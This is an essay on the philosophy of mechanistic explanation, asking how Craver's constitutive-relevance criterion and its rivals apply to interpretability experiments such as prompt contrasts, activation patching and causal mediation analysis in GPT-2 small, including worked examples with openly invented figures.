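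The second premise is a fair reading of CR2, which uses the words "ideal intervention". Baumgartner and Casini also take Craver's theory to require ideal interventions on the phenomenon as a whole. Craver and colleagues now reject the premise and rewrite the condition to remove this requirement. They also point out that Craver warned against the confusion in the 2007 book. In a footnote to the page that describes intervening by supplying the right conditions, he insists that the relation between a component and the behavior of the whole is not causal.

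This footnote makes it more plausible that Craver was describing what experimenters do and then borrowed a definition that did not fit it. The argument is effective against the definition because it shows that the change the doctor makes with the treadmill is not an ideal intervention on the heart's behavior with respect to the heart's own muscle cells. It doesn't show that the doctor has failed to change how the heart behaves.

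Much of the support for the third premise comes from the idea that a cause must be distinct from its effect. The philosopher David Lewis, whom both Craver and colleagues and Craver and Bechtel quote, gave the example of speaking a sentence: saying the whole sentence does not cause the saying of its first half. Craver and Bechtel add that causes usually come before their effects, whereas a whole and its parts change together. They also say that causation usually runs in one direction, whereas a change in either the whole or its parts comes with a change in the other. They admit that none of these points is decisive, because someone could adopt a looser notion of causation.

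Kistler doubts that the point about distinctness applies to mechanisms. Lewis meant parts as understood in mereology, the formal theory of parts and wholes, on which a whole exists as soon as its parts do. But the atoms of a molecule could all exist without forming it, because they also have to bond. If the parts of a mechanism are not parts in Lewis's sense, his requirement doesn't rule out their being causes or effects of the whole. Kistler leaves the question open and then treats constitution as non-causal, as most of the literature does.

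GPT-2 small is like the molecule in this respect. The same heads connected in another order would not produce the same preference, so the behavior is more than a collection of activities, though it still contains them. A molecule may be more than its atoms, but changing one atom already changes the molecule, and it would be odd to call the change in the atom a separate effect of the change in the molecule. Kistler's doubt weakens one reason for the ban on causation between levels, but it doesn't provide an example of a behavior that acts on its own parts. The supervenience argument would need another reason to exclude diagrams A and B, and in a transformer the one-way flow of the forward pass is a good reason to exclude A.

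Woodward offers something closer to an example, which Amin discusses in *The Philosopher's Error*. A nerve cell's membrane has a voltage across it, and the channels that let ions through are part of the membrane. Changing the voltage changes how the channels behave after a very short delay. Woodward concludes that distinctness applies to variables, not to things, so a variable that describes a whole can affect a variable that describes one of its parts.

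The running total, to which many heads contribute, is a fairly good counterpart in a transformer. A researcher can overwrite it after the fifth layer and record a head in the sixth, and this can meet all four of Woodward's conditions. But the researcher has changed the state of the computation at one stage, and the head that responds belongs to the next. As in Hal's muscles, one part of the activity affects a later part. This does not give the researcher a way to change the whole episode first and the head afterward.

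Amin finds it odd to count the variables as causes while denying that the whole affects its parts, and argues that a whole can act on its parts by constraining them, as the brain's wiring does. Amin describes a study that compared a model of the brain's real wiring with a randomized version and found that the real wiring made it easier for the brain to move from one state of activity to another. The equivalent in GPT-2 small would be its architecture and weights, which limit what any head can do with a given prompt. They may well count as causes of this kind, but a prompt contrast leaves them unchanged, so it cannot manipulate them.

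In the drug trial, the no-bypass condition excludes the rival explanation that the patients may have recovered because someone gave them a pill and not because of what was in it. The head's activity does not compete with the behavior as an explanation in this way. Craver and colleagues similarly distinguish a manipulation that happens to change two independent things, either of which might explain the result, from one that necessarily changes the supposed effect because the supposed cause contains it. Woodward has since relaxed the definition so that changes in whatever a variable supervenes on no longer count as a bypass.

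## The view that only the input is manipulated

Weinberger (2017) points out in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation* that "intervening on a behavior" is ambiguous. It can mean starting the behavior or changing something that happens at a later stage. For example, starting a rat on a maze does not ensure that the rat will reach the end.

Harinen removes the ambiguity by replacing Craver's single variable for the behavior with two, one for the input that triggers the behavior and one for the output. The activity of the part remains a separate variable. The experimenter sets the input, records the part's activity and checks the output. The philosopher Prychitko later made a similar proposal, and Craver and colleagues took up both in 2021. On this view, a prompt contrast manipulates only the prompt, and the top-down half of the test requires no other manipulation.

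Craver and colleagues therefore add a fourth diagram to the three that Baumgartner and Gebharter rejected. For the John and Mary sentences, its arrows run from the researcher's choice to the name in the prompt, then through the head to the logits, and none connects a whole with its own part. The researcher still needs an ideal intervention, but only on the name in the prompt, where Woodward's conditions are easy to meet.

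### The three conditions

Craver and colleagues call the input ψin and the output ψout. For a head in the John and Mary task, ψin can be the repetition of "John" and ψout can be a clear preference for "Mary".

| Condition | For any part | For an attention head |
|---|---|---|
| CR1i | The experimenter sets up ψin while inhibiting the part, and ψout changes or fails to occur | The researcher runs the John sentence with the head ablated, and the preference for "Mary" weakens or disappears |
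| CR1e | The experimenter stimulates the part, and ψout occurs | The researcher patches the head's activity from the John run into the Alex run, and the preference appears |
| CR2* | The experimenter sets up ψin, finds that ψout occurs, and also finds the part active | The researcher runs the John sentence, confirms that the model prefers "Mary", and finds the head active in a way that it is not on the Alex sentence |

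A fourth condition, matching, requires the part to do the same kind of thing, to a similar degree, in all three experiments. The four conditions together are meant to be sufficient for constitutive relevance.

The last row needs the Alex sentence as a control. An attention head always adds something to the running total, so finding it "active" on the John sentence alone would mean very little.

Checking the output excludes runs in which the model received the input but did not show the behavior. For example, GPT-2 small occasionally prefers the wrong name, and a recording from one of those runs would not count toward CR2*.

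CR1e is the hardest condition for a single head to meet because it requires the output to occur, whereas CR1i requires only that the output change. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the John sentence and 0.2 on the Alex sentence, and patching one head raises the Alex difference to 1.1. The patch has clearly changed the output, but whether the preference has "occurred" depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. Craver and colleagues mostly treat their variables as switches that are on or off, and refer to the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the general case.

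They also reject the common description of top-down experiments as merely correlational. The experimenter produces the input, so a difference in a part of the model is evidence that the input caused it. This seems right for prompt contrasts. If the researcher changes only a name in the prompt and a head behaves differently, the head must be responding to that change.

### Lying between the input and the output

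The experiments test whether a part is constitutively relevant to a behavior. Craver and colleagues also say what makes a part relevant, which they call causal betweenness: the behavior's input helps to cause the part's activity, which in turn helps to cause the behavior's output.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defined causal betweenness in terms of probabilities. Roughly, B lies between A and C if B makes C more likely than A does, and if knowing A doesn't help us predict C once we know B. Wesley Salmon objected that a causal chain can pass through an unlikely step, as when a soccer ball goes into the goal off the referee's head. Craver and colleagues accept the objection and require a continuous process in which each event helps produce the next.

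Similarly, a transformer head might respond to the repeated name by lowering the logit of "Mary", while other heads raise it by more. Ablating this head changes the answer's logit, so it meets CR1i. But stimulating it would only make the model less likely to answer "Mary", so it fails CR1e. The three conditions can therefore exclude a head that is causally between the prompt and the answer.

Craver and colleagues accept that their test misses some components, and give two examples. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other takes over its work, so the inhibitory experiment may show no change. Similarly, if two heads each pass along the right name, removing either one could show no change. The other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in which the axle between the pedals turns. Nobody can ride without it, but pedaling doesn't change it and stimulating it won't move the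 bicycle. A head would be similar if it added the same thing on every prompt and later layers relied on it.

The bracket shows that "causally between" is not as clear as it first seems. Baumgartner and Casini find three possible meanings:

- **Path:** the part lies on some causal path from the input to the output. CR2* and either of the other two experiments would then be enough to establish this, so one experiment is redundant and the matching condition has no purpose.
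- **Process:** particular values of the input, the part and the output must also form a chain. The drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain level causes hair growth. If the drug cannot lower it that far, there is a path from the drug to hair growth but no process. The matching condition seems meant to deal with such cases, though Baumgartner and Casini have a counterexample in which all the conditions hold and there is still no process.
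- **Modulation:** the part either lies on the path or affects how the path works. This would include the bracket, but also gravity and the friction of the road.

Baumgartner and Casini also note that pedaling has no effect on the bracket, so the bracket can't be causally between the pedaling and the moving. The process meaning suits transformers best. Saying that a head helped produce "Mary" on the John sentence means that what it did on that run, because of that prompt, made a difference to the logits. The modulation meaning would bring back the background conditions that Craver wanted to exclude.

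### Whether the input belongs to the behavior

Craver and colleagues treat the input and output as boundaries that lie outside the process. In the 2007 book, Craver instead described inputs and outputs as constituting the behavior. On that earlier view, changing the prompt would change part of the behavior, whereas on the newer view it changes something just before the behavior starts.

To apply this view to a transformer, researchers must decide exactly where the input ends. The text of the prompt is clearly outside the network, but the model's first step is to replace each token with its embedding. If the text is the input, then the embedding of the second "John" lies between the input and the output. It also passes every test. Patching it into the Alex run in place of the embedding of "Alex" makes the rest of that run the same as the John run, so it restores the whole preference. By these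 conditions, the embedding of a name would be an ideal component of the mechanism for finding the recipient, although it does nothing to find the recipient. Researchers can avoid this by counting the embeddings as the input, but then whether something is a component depends partly on where they decide the input ends.

Krickel treats the early stages as part of the behavior. Her example is a mouse swimming in a water maze, a pool of cloudy liquid with a platform hidden under the surface. The swim has spatial parts, such as the activity of the mouse's hippocampus, a brain region that helps it find its way. The swim also has temporal parts, which are things the whole mouse does for some of the time, such as turning left or reaching the platform. A temporal part can affect a later spatial part. For example, turning left changes what the hippocampus does a moment afterward, which changes when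 the mouse finds the platform.

On Krickel's definition, a part's activity is constitutively relevant to a behavior if it is a spatial part of the behavior, is caused by some temporal part of the behavior, and causes some temporal part of the behavior. The mouse's stomach is inside the mouse and active during the swim, but its activity normally meets neither causal requirement. To test whether some part of the swim causes the hippocampus's activity, Krickel suggests comparing two swims that differ only in where the mouse enters the pool, which is the same design as a prompt contrast.

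Krickel counts being put into the pool as a temporal part of the swim, so the closest equivalent in a transformer is probably the model taking in the prompt. Swapping "John" for "Alex" would then manipulate the behavior itself, though only its first stage, and the heads would respond to that stage.

This definition has trouble with the earliest components, since no part of the behavior comes before them. Krickel responds by dividing the first stage into shorter ones until some part of the behavior does come before them. That works for a mouse, whose movements can be divided almost without limit. A forward pass, however, is a fixed series of steps, and only the token comes before the embedding. One could look at how the chip fetches the embedding from memory, but that would be a different mechanism.

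Krickel's view has an advantage for longer behaviors. If a researcher replaces the third word of a paragraph that a model is writing, this changes both an early part of the paragraph and the input to everything after it, so it is not very natural to say that the researcher changed only the input.

When studying a single forward pass, people who hold either view would do the same runs and almost always identify the same attention heads. They disagree about whether the prompt, or the model's act of taking it in, is part of the model's behavior.

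### Total, direct and indirect effects

Craver and colleagues describe constitutive relevance as a kind of causal mediation. Causal mediation analysis, as Pearl developed it, measures how much of a cause's effect goes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Weinberger explains it with an imaginary drug that lowers cholesterol but raises blood pressure, and that may work better in people with high blood pressure. To find out whether it would still work if a second drug kept blood pressure down, its makers need to know the first drug's effect on people whose blood pressure stays where it would have been without that drug.

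In a transformer, the prompt corresponds to the drug, a head's activity to blood pressure, and the logit difference to cholesterol. The example below needs only four runs, and its figures are invented.

| Logit difference | Head's activity from the Alex sentence | Head's activity from the John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Alex sentence | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| John sentence | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The values 0.2 and 3.0 come from ordinary runs. The other two come from patching the head's activity from one sentence into the other. Let D(p, h) be the logit difference on prompt p when the head has the activity that it normally has on prompt h. With the Alex sentence as the baseline, the three effects are:

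- **Total effect:** D(John, John) − D(Alex, Alex) = 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. This is the effect of changing the prompt and letting everything respond.
- **Natural direct effect:** D(John, Alex) − D(Alex, Alex) = 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2. This is the effect of changing the prompt while the head behaves as if nothing had changed.
- **Natural indirect effect:** D(Alex, John) − D(Alex, Alex) = 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. This is the effect of leaving the prompt alone while the head behaves as if it had changed.

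Weinberger illustrates the indirect effect with a refrigerator. Closing the door presses a button that turns off the light. To check that the door works through the button, we can leave the door open and press the button ourselves.

"Direct" only means that the effect does not go through this head. The 2.2 still reaches the logits through the rest of the network. "Natural" means that the head is set to a value it takes on one of the two prompts. Weinberger points out that setting a mediator to an arbitrary value would tell us little about what it contributes when nobody interferes with it. The same objection applies to setting a head's output to zero.

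The direct and indirect effects add up to 3.1, more than the total effect of 2.8, because of an interaction between the head and the rest of the network. Switching the head's activity from its Alex value to its John value adds 0.9 on the Alex sentence but 0.6 on the John sentence. Perhaps other heads are already pushing toward "Mary" on the John sentence, leaving this one less to add. If the switch added the same amount on both sentences, the direct and indirect effects would sum to the total.

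The total effect still exactly equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, a relation Weinberger takes from Pearl. Starting from the John sentence and giving the head its Alex value changes the difference by 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6, so the total effect is 2.2 − (−0.6) = 2.8. Depending on the direction of patching, a researcher could therefore report that this head accounts for 32 percent (0.9 of 2.8) or 21 percent (0.6 of 2.8) of the total effect. Both figures are correct, since they measure the effects of different patches.

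These quantities correspond closely to the three conditions. The indirect effect is a graded version of CR1e, and the indirect effect of the reverse change is a graded version of CR1i. CR2* is built into both, because if a head did the same thing on both prompts, patching would replace its activity with an identical copy and the indirect effect would be zero. A nonzero indirect effect therefore shows that the head responds to the change in the prompt and that its response affects the answer. Patching also satisfies the matching condition, because the researcher inserts the value that the other prompt produced.

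So on the three-variable account, a single patching experiment can cover both halves of Craver's test. Zero ablation still has to be paired with a prompt contrast, because it may lower the logit difference even for a head that never responds to the name.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this method to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They gave GPT-2 models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They then replaced "nurse" with "man", which makes "he" the expected pronoun. They defined the total effect as the resulting change in the ratio of the two probabilities.

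To find the indirect effect of a neuron, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave the neuron the value it had with "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. They also measured the effects of attention heads, and found that a fairly small share of the network accounted for much of the indirect effect.

Swapping a word in the prompt does not change the model's bias. Vig and colleagues needed only an input that would bring the bias out and another to compare it with, which matches the three-variable account's description of a top-down experiment.

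Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a related design in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model retrieves facts. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, such as "The Space Needle", until the model could no longer correctly complete a sentence about it. They then restored the model's original internal state at one place at a time to see where this recovered the right answer. Their input intervention changed the embeddings but not the text, so it falls on the boundary that Craver and colleagues do not define.

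### Whether anything is left of constitution

The resemblance to mediation analysis has also led to an objection. Craver's original criterion was meant to describe a part-whole relation distinct from causation, but the revised conditions describe a cause, an intermediate step and an effect. Weinberger makes this point against Harinen's version, and Baumgartner and Casini extend it to the version by Craver and colleagues. In their view, the revised conditions turn finding a mechanism's components into the ordinary problem of finding the causal structure between two variables, and make constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation.

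One could reply that the head is still part of the whole process, and the process is not one of its causes. Weinberger answers that "part-whole relationships are cheap." If X causes Y and Y causes Z, then Y is part of the whole chain, and neither Y nor the chain causes the other, but giving the chain a name explains nothing further.

Krickel's definition avoids some of this because it requires a component to be a spatial part of the thing whose behavior is being explained. Craver and colleagues dropped the corresponding requirement from the 2007 version as unnecessary. They see the convergence with causal modeling as a sign that they are on the right track.

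For work on transformers, the loss does not seem very serious. A researcher who asks how GPT-2 small gets from a repeated name to "Mary" wants to know the steps in between, and a causal account gives them. Weinberger also argues that intermediate steps are worth studying, whether or not we call them components, because they help us predict whether a cause will still have its effect when circumstances change. In the invented example, we can predict from the direct effect that a repeated "John" would still raise the logit difference by 2.2 if an engineer fixed the head at its Alex value.

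A more practical objection is that the revised conditions never rule anything out. They are only sufficient, so a head that fails them may still be relevant, and they give no grounds for faulting an explanation that includes it. Baumgartner and Casini think this abandons the main purpose of Craver's theory, which was to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. On that theory, a good explanation includes all the relevant components and only those.

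This matters for circuits because a circuit is a claim about which parts of the network to leave out as well as which to include. In practice, researchers go beyond the three conditions by treating a head with no measurable indirect effect as outside the circuit, at least for the prompts they tried. This is often reasonable, but it could be wrong if a backup head compensates or two effects cancel out. Craver and colleagues refuse to draw the inference because of the kidney and bracket examples.

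### Whether there are still levels

Kistler objects that the account eliminates levels of mechanism. If a behavior is just the causal chain between its input and output, we can replace it with a chain of its parts' activities. Each part also has an input and an output, so we can replace its activity in the same way, and so on until only one long chain of the smallest steps remains. Grouping some of those steps under a name would only label them, so there would be no mechanisms above the bottom level. Kistler calls this result mechanistic nihilism.

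For a transformer, we could start with the step from the repeated name to the preference for "Mary" and replace it with the activities of several heads. If we then replaced each head's activity with the multiplications and additions that make it up, the final chain would contain a huge number of arithmetic steps and no heads.

Kistler doubts that the chain in nature has a bottom level, or that the notion of causation applies in fundamental physics. The first doubt is weaker for a transformer, because arithmetic is a natural bottom level when we are describing the computation and not the chip. Kistler's appeal to scientific practice applies better to transformers. Biologists touch whole worms and record from whole neurons, and being able to manipulate something is a good reason to think it real. Researchers likewise overwrite whole heads and record what happens. The division into heads is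 also built into the network, since its designers gave each head its own weights.

Craver and colleagues deny that their account does away with levels. They place the whole process at a higher level than the activities that make it up, and its input and output at neither level because they lie outside the process. Kistler replies that the whole process is not a variable in their causal model, so no experiment bears on it directly.

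Kistler's repair is to specify a level for each intervention and measurement. An intervention is level-specific if it belongs to the same level as the variable that it changes. In a top-down experiment on the worm:

1. The experimenter touches the worm's head with an instrument of about the same size as the head, which is an intervention at the level of the whole worm.
2. A few milliseconds later, an electrode records from a single neuron, which is a measurement at the level of neurons.
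3. The experimenter watches through a magnifying glass as the worm backs away, which is a measurement at the level of the whole worm again.

Bottom-up experiments are similar, except that the electrode changes the neuron's activity. Each experiment establishes only causal relations, but some of these relations cross levels. The researcher makes a small causal model for each part and combines the models. If a part lies inside the worm and its activity falls between the touch and the retreat, the combined model can represent that activity as constituting the behavior. Kistler also states the resulting criterion as both necessary and sufficient, so it can exclude parts, but it would then seem to exclude the bracket too.

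To apply this to transformers, we need to know whether a prompt is at the level of the whole model. We can't use size to decide, because nothing in the computation has a size in the way that a worm and a neuron do. The best argument that a prompt is at that level is that it goes to the model as a whole. A user cannot direct a sentence to one head, and the sentence affects each head only through the model's normal processing. Patching, by contrast, can change one head without changing the heads beside it.

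A researcher who replaces the second "John" in a prompt with "Alex" changes one token. They could instead leave "John" in the prompt and overwrite its embedding with the embedding of "Alex", and everything after that step would be identical. Yet typing a name looks like an intervention on the whole model, while overwriting one embedding looks like an intervention on a small part of it. If the two interventions are at different levels, the difference lies only in how the researcher made the change and doesn't affect what the network does next. That makes levels look rather like the labels that Kistler wanted to avoid.

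The final step of Kistler's method also excludes very little here. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small meet its requirements for position and timing on every prompt, because they are all inside the model and run after the prompt goes in and before the logits come out. The same requirements can help a biologist separate the relevant neurons from other things in and around the worm.

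## The view that one prompt changes the behavior and its parts together

Some philosophers accept that swapping "John" for "Alex" manipulates the preference for "Mary", but think that nobody can manipulate a behavior without also manipulating some of its parts. They call such an intervention fat-handed because it directly changes more than its intended target. They disagree about whether fat-handed interventions can reveal which parts belong to a mechanism.

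### Woodward's exemption

In 2015 Woodward relaxed two of the four conditions on interventions, the no-bypass and independence conditions. As Kistler presents the revised version, an intervention on a whole may also change whatever the whole supervenes on. If the preference for "Mary" supervenes on what certain attention heads do, swapping the name can be a proper intervention on the preference even though the name reaches those heads by another route.

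Kistler reports Blanchard's 2023 objection that the relaxed definition is too broad because it attributes to wholes "causal abilities that belong to their parts only". Suppose one head in the mechanism detects the repeated name, and its output also raises the logit of "him". Swapping "John" for "Alex" changes the preference for "Mary" and, through that one head, the logit of "him". Under the relaxed definition, we could conclude that the whole process of choosing "Mary" affected the logit of "him", when only that head did.

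Woodward wrote the exemption for testing causal claims, not for finding a mechanism's parts. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, argue that the exemption would make Craver's test circular. A researcher would have to know whether the preference supervenes on a head before knowing whether the swap is a permitted intervention on the preference with respect to that head. In a transformer, one could avoid this circularity by saying that the preference supervenes on all the heads and neurons together, which is certainly true. But then the exemption covers every head, and the top-down half of the test counts any head that responds to the name as part of the mechanism.

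### One change per level

Baumgartner and colleagues propose a stricter kind of fat-handed intervention, which they call horizontally surgical. It may change a behavior and a part together, but only under these conditions:

- It causes a change in the part's activity.
- If it changes both the part and the behavior, the two changes happen at the same time.
- It directly causes at most one change on each level below the behavior.

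They illustrate the conditions with an amplifier that contains two transistors and a heat sink. Applying a voltage makes the amplifier work and warms the heat sink, but the heat sink warms only after a transistor does, so the second condition excludes the heat sink from the mechanism. A hammer could smash a transistor and a disconnected heat sink at the same moment. The third condition rules out this intervention because the hammer directly changes two parts on the same level.

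A single intervention that meets the conditions is supposed to be enough to show that a part belongs to the mechanism. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the intervention changes the behavior and, at the same time, a part that does not belong to the mechanism. The change in the behavior must then consist in a simultaneous change in another part, on the same level as the first, that does belong. Simultaneous changes can't cause each other, so the intervention must have changed both parts directly, which the third condition forbids.

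Baumgartner and colleagues are inclined to make the condition necessary as well as sufficient, and Kistler objects to that stronger version. First, if a behavior is a series of activities, an intervention that sets it off directly causes only the first of them, so the later ones never meet the condition. Second, some activities run in parallel. When the worm *C. elegans* is touched harshly, several sensory neurons respond at once, and within each neuron many channel molecules change shape at once. Kistler also points out that experimenters in practice change one thing and measure another slightly later, so they are tracking causes and effects rather than simultaneous changes.

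All three objections apply to prompt contrasts. In the John sentence, the second "John" and the four words after it occupy five positions, and at each one, all 12 heads in GPT-2 small's first layer take in at least a little of the changed name. One new token can therefore alter 60 head outputs in the first layer alone.

One could reply that the swap directly changes only the name's embedding, and changes the heads through it. But then the test could pick out only the embedding, which is Kistler's point about chains. Even the embedding doesn't quite qualify, because it is a list of 768 numbers and two names will differ in most of them, so the swap changes hundreds of numbers at once.

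Patching a single head comes much closer if we ignore levels below heads. But the researcher usually measures the preference after the last layer, so the timing problem remains.

### The No De-Coupling theory

An earlier theory, from Baumgartner and Casini's *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), treats repeated failure to change the behavior without changing its parts as evidence about those parts, rather than looking for a special kind of intervention.

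Suppose a head changes whenever the preference for "Mary" does. The head may be part of the mechanism, or the prompts may have affected two separate things. Both hypotheses fit the recordings so far, but if the head and the preference are separate, researchers should eventually find a way to change the preference without changing the head. If they never do, the better explanation is that the head is part of the mechanism, because otherwise the pattern would be a coincidence. This inference is abductive, meaning that it accepts a hypothesis because it gives the best explanation.

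Baumgartner and Casini restated the theory in 2025 with four conditions. Applied to a transformer, they say that a head belongs to the mechanism if and only if it is a member of some set of components for which these hold:

- **Parthood:** the components' activity is part of the behavior in space and time.
- **Coupling:** every cause of the behavior that researchers have considered also changes at least one component in the set.
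- **Minimality:** removing any component from the set would break the coupling.
- **No De-Coupling:** the coupling survives however many further causes of the behavior researchers add.

On this theory, a prompt contrast is evidence even though it is not an ideal intervention on the behavior. Each new prompt that changes the preference tests whether the components in the set change with it, and the set is wrong if none of them do.

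*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on the Brains blog, argues that Baumgartner and Casini's criticism of Craver also applies to their own theory. According to the post, a part's activity partly makes up the behavior, so the two are not distinct enough for a cause to reach them along separate paths. Woodward has similarly denied that the behavior and the part's activity are effects of a common cause, because an experimenter should be able to fix such effects independently. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the label "common cause" doesn't matter and that "two-path cause" would do as well. In their view, the paths differ simply because a behavior and its part are not identical.

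In a transformer, the prompt affects the logits only through the components, so the extra path to the behavior exists only in the philosophers' diagram. This matters less for the test, which checks only whether the behavior ever changes without a change in the components.

### Three heads and two prompts

The set of all components in a transformer always satisfies coupling, because the behavior cannot change unless at least one component does. Minimality therefore has to be the main ground for excluding heads.

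Suppose head A lowers the score of any name that occurs twice, and head B raises the score of "Mary" if the name appears in the first clause. Head C also responds to repeated names, but its normal output has no effect on the choice. The results below are invented.

| Change to the John sentence | Preference for "Mary" | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alex" replaces the second "John" | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |
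| "Sue" replaces "Mary" | Changes | Same | Changes | Same |
| A patch overwrites head A alone | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |

The set of all three heads satisfies coupling, since at least one head changes in every row. It is not minimal, because A and B satisfy coupling without C. Neither A nor B is enough alone, because A does not change in the Sue row and B does not change in the Alex row.

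If the researcher had run only the two prompt contrasts, they could have chosen C instead of A, since B and C also cover both swaps. As long as A and C respond to the same prompts, prompt contrasts alone cannot separate them. The patch separates them because it changes the preference while B and C stay the same. Bottom-up experiments are therefore still necessary under this theory, even though it drops Craver's two-way test.

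Two contrasts and a patch sort these heads provisionally, and no number of further tests would settle the matter. Overwriting a fourth head, D, might change the preference without changing A or B. The set of A and B would then fail, although both heads could still belong to the mechanism as part of a larger set that includes D. Baumgartner and Casini give no general rule for when to stop, but they call for a battery of tests that vary both the manipulations and the background conditions. The John sentence has 14 tokens, so there are 703,584 ways to change exactly one of them. A researcher could run all of these on a model as small as GPT-2, but would still not have tested changes to two tokens at once or every possible patch.

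Patching a head with a large enough value can dominate the logits, even if that head normally has no influence on them. Overwriting C with such a value would change the preference while A and B stayed the same, so the set would have to include C. The theory seems to need a limit on patches, such as allowing only values that a head takes on real prompts.

Minimality may also exclude parts that belong to the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini use the example of a cruising car, whose mechanism includes the engine, the transmission and the wheels but not the air conditioning or the ashtray. The car rarely changes speed without its wheels turning differently, so the wheels alone come close to satisfying coupling, which makes the engine look redundant.

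The problem is worse in a transformer. Suppose that A gets its information about the repetition from an earlier head, E, which operates at the position of the second "John" and so affects the logits only through later components. For E to belong to a minimal set, some experiment must change both the preference and E while leaving every other member of the set the same. The researcher could then repeat that experiment, holding E at its original value and every other component at its value from the first run. The preference would change exactly as before, but nothing in the set would change, so the set fails. The theory would therefore exclude heads that detect the repeated name, which are central to Wang and colleagues' explanation.

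A defender could say that detecting the name is an early stage of the behavior, so changing the detection already changes the behavior. But then the behavior includes more than the final preference, and a single variable for that preference does not represent it. Krickel makes a related complaint that accounts based on fat-handed interventions use one variable for something that unfolds over time.

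### Copying colored blocks

Baumgartner and Casini left open whether scientists reason in this way. *Constitutive relevance in cognitive science* (van Eck, 2018) argues that they do, using eye-movement experiments that Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz published in 1995. People copied a pattern of colored blocks on a computer screen. They looked back at the pattern far more often than they needed to, in some cases up to 18 times when 4 would have been enough. When they had to keep their eyes on the center of the screen, they took three times as long.

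The philosopher David Kaplan had treated these two results as the two halves of Craver's test. In van Eck's account, the instruction to copy the pattern manipulates the behavior, which makes it a close counterpart to a prompt. Van Eck also points out that the researchers ran further experiments, in which they made all the blocks the same color, moved the pattern farther away, and replaced the computer mouse with real blocks. People looked at the pattern less often in the first two of these experiments, but they never stopped looking at it. Van Eck reads the series as an attempt to break the coupling between copying and eye movements. Under Craver's criterion, the researchers could have stopped after two experiments.

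This is only modest support for the theory, because researchers have ordinary reasons to run more experiments, whatever they think about constitution. Ballard and colleagues, for example, used real blocks to test whether people looked back so often only because the mouse slowed them down. Van Eck acknowledges that they did not describe their aims in terms of constitution or coupling.

A second case, a memory experiment by Johansson and Johansson, is more useful for interpreting ablations. People had to recall pictures while keeping their eyes still, which slowed their recall of where objects were in relation to each other, but not of which way each object faced. Van Eck argues that the unchanged recall of direction doesn't break the coupling, because a part can change without changing the behavior. By the same reasoning, if ablating a head leaves the preference for "Mary" intact, that alone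 is no evidence against the head being a component of the behavior. Only a change in the preference without a change in the components would break the coupling.

### Intervening on a step in an algorithm

Researchers who study causal abstraction relate a whole to its parts differently. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use two causal models of the same system. The variables of the high-level model are steps in an algorithm, and those of the low-level model are parts of the network. In the simplest version, each step corresponds to a group of parts, and a rule translates the parts' values into a value for the step. A researcher intervenes on a step by setting the whole group to values that translate into the desired value.

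Their example is a task in which a system is given two pairs of objects and must determine whether both pairs match or both differ. A natural algorithm compares the first two objects, compares the second two, and then compares the results. In a small network built for the task, one neuron computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the first two objects. Both neurons output zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so together they correspond to the algorithm's first comparison.

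To set this comparison to "different", a researcher can give the neurons the values 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, or 2 and 0. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that there are typically many low-level ways to carry out one high-level intervention. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every permitted intervention *i* satisfies this equation:

τ(result of the network under *i*) = result of the algorithm under ω(*i*)

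The map τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. Intervening on the network and then applying τ must give the same result as translating the intervention with ω and then running the algorithm under it.

On this view, an intervention on a step is no longer fat-handed in the sense that causes trouble, because setting the two neurons is the same act as setting the comparison, described at another level. The comparison and its neurons belong to different models, so no diagram has separate arrows from the researcher to each.

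*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) brings activation patching and causal mediation analysis into the same framework. In the John and Mary task, one step of the algorithm might be "find the repeated name". A researcher could run the model on the sentence in which "Mary" occurs twice, save the activity of all the heads thought to carry out this step, and patch it into the model's run on the sentence in which "John" occurs twice. If the model follows this algorithm, it should now prefer "John". Changing several heads at once is not a problem, because the patch targets the whole group.

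But the patch manipulates one step, not the whole behavior. Geiger and colleagues treat a new prompt as an intervention on the model's input variables. For purely behavioral tests, they use a high-level model with only two variables, the input and the output. Swapping "John" for "Alex" changes which name the algorithm finds repeated, if any, but only as an effect of the new input. Causal abstraction therefore agrees with the view that a researcher who changes the prompt sets only the input. It removes the fat-handedness problem for interventions on steps and doesn't require an intervention on the whole behavior.

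The groups also need not consist of whole heads or neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with the pairs, no direct grouping of neurons matched the algorithm. They found a match only after rotating the space of a layer's activity, which means describing the same activity along new axes that can each combine many neurons. Intervening on a step then shifts many neurons together along some of these axes, and there may be no clear answer to whether a particular neuron belongs to the mechanism. The result also depends on which translations researchers allow. Rotations are fairly modest, but Geiger and colleagues warn that looser limits could lead to too many claims about what a network represents.

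## Instructions and examples that change the task while the question stays the same

Swapping "John" for "Alex" changes the item a model works on but not the task. Other changes to a prompt alter the task while the question stays the same. If a prompt ends with "hot →", a capable language model will usually continue with "cold" when the lines before it pair words with their opposites, and with "chaud" when they pair English words with French ones. Researchers call this in-context learning because the examples in the prompt determine the task while the model's weights stay the same. An instruction such as "Translate into French" can replace the examples.

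| Item | Answer after antonym examples | Answer after English-French examples |
|---|---|---|
| hot | cold | chaud |
| big | small | grand |
| clean | dirty | propre |

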